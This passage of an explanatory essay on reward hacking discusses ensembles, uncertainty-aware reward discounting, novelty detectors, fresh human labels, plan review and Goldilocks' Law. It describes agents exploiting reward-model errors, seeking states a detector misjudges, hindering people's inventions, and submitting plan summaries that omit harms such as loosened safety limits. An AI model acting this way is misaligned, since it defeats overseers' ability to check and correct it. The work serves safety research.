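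But L has to be low enough in every state the agent can reach, and a strong search will look for states where it isn't. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share, so three models trained without any examples of train collisions might all give one a score of about 9. Nvidia's attack on leading reward models used one model to recognise answers that another overrated, which shows that their errors differ at least partly, but this method could not find answers that both overrated.

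*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree widely or when human raters do. In experiments with simulated raters in small grid worlds, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method assumes that the reward is never far wrong where the ensemble members and the raters all agree, and shared errors would break that assumption. The ensemble members also estimate future returns from the same proxy, so they could come to agree on a wrong reward as they gain experience.

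Developers could instead train a detector to recognise unfamiliar outcomes and penalise all of them. This may be easier than judging those outcomes, since a person can often tell that something is strange without knowing whether it is good. The agent would still have a reason to look for outcomes that the detector wrongly classifies as familiar.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states would also penalise welcome novelties, such as the first vaccines. If the penalty applied to the state of the world and not just to the agent's own actions, the agent would have a reason to stop other people from inventing them. The penalty was meant to compensate for gaps in the reward model, but a capable agent would treat it as part of its goal, and people do not want the world to stay as it is.

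### Fresh human labels

Collecting new human judgements during training adds to the familiar states instead of confining the agent to them. These judgements correct errors in the reward model that the agent finds by trial, provided people can see and undo the results.

Fresh labels come too late if a plan does permanent damage the first time the agent carries it out. The planner in the earlier example carries out all 100 overrated options before it reaches a correctly scored one, so permanent damage is certain if any of them is irreversible.

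People could avoid this by judging plans before the agent acts. The planner would submit its highest-scoring plan, people would correct the score if necessary, and the planner would submit the next. After at most 101 reviews, it would have a correctly scored plan, without carrying out any overrated ones. Planning would then help, because it brings the most dangerous errors to people's attention first.

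Human review of plans works only if people can tell from a description what a plan would do. The agent's predictions must be accurate and include the harmful effects, which is hardest to ensure for unfamiliar plans. For example, a plan to run an energy grid might look excellent if its summary lists the expected outages but omits that the plan loosens safety limits. Reviews also take time, so developers will be tempted to skip them for decisions that seem routine.

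Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Asking relies on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so it fails when the agent is confident but wrong, as an ensemble fails when all its members are.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues showed that a capable agent may need an impractical amount of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. They also proved that a weaker agent can benefit from very little information, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

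λ × (expected score) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best policies that someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. The number λ is the optimisation pressure, equivalent to 1/β in the KL penalty. The theorem holds if there is some chance that these policies differ in how good they really are. For any amount of information greater than zero, there is then a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a positive λ, with which the agent does better on average than without optimisation.

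When λ is very small, the average true reward changes by approximately λ times the covariance between the score and the true reward under P₀. A proxy that is only slightly better than a guess has a positive covariance, so a small λ raises the average true reward. For example, if the covariance is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the gain is about 0.001.

The theorem guarantees that some proxy and some λ work together, but not that a suitable λ exists for the proxy developers have, or that the gain is large enough to matter, so developers can't use it to decide where to stop. The right amount of optimisation pressure depends on the proxy's errors and on what the agent can do in its environment, so it may change when either does. Marklund and colleagues note that limiting capabilities also limits the value a system can produce.

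Developers could search harder in small steps and stop when human judges see the results get worse. This is reasonable if the decline is gradual and reversible. But in the railway yard with 1,024 settings, a moderate search raised the average true reward while making a collision more than 20 times as likely. The probability of a collision was still only 2.3%, so judges who saw 30 outcomes would have an even chance of seeing no collision. If they saw none, they would probably recommend searching harder.
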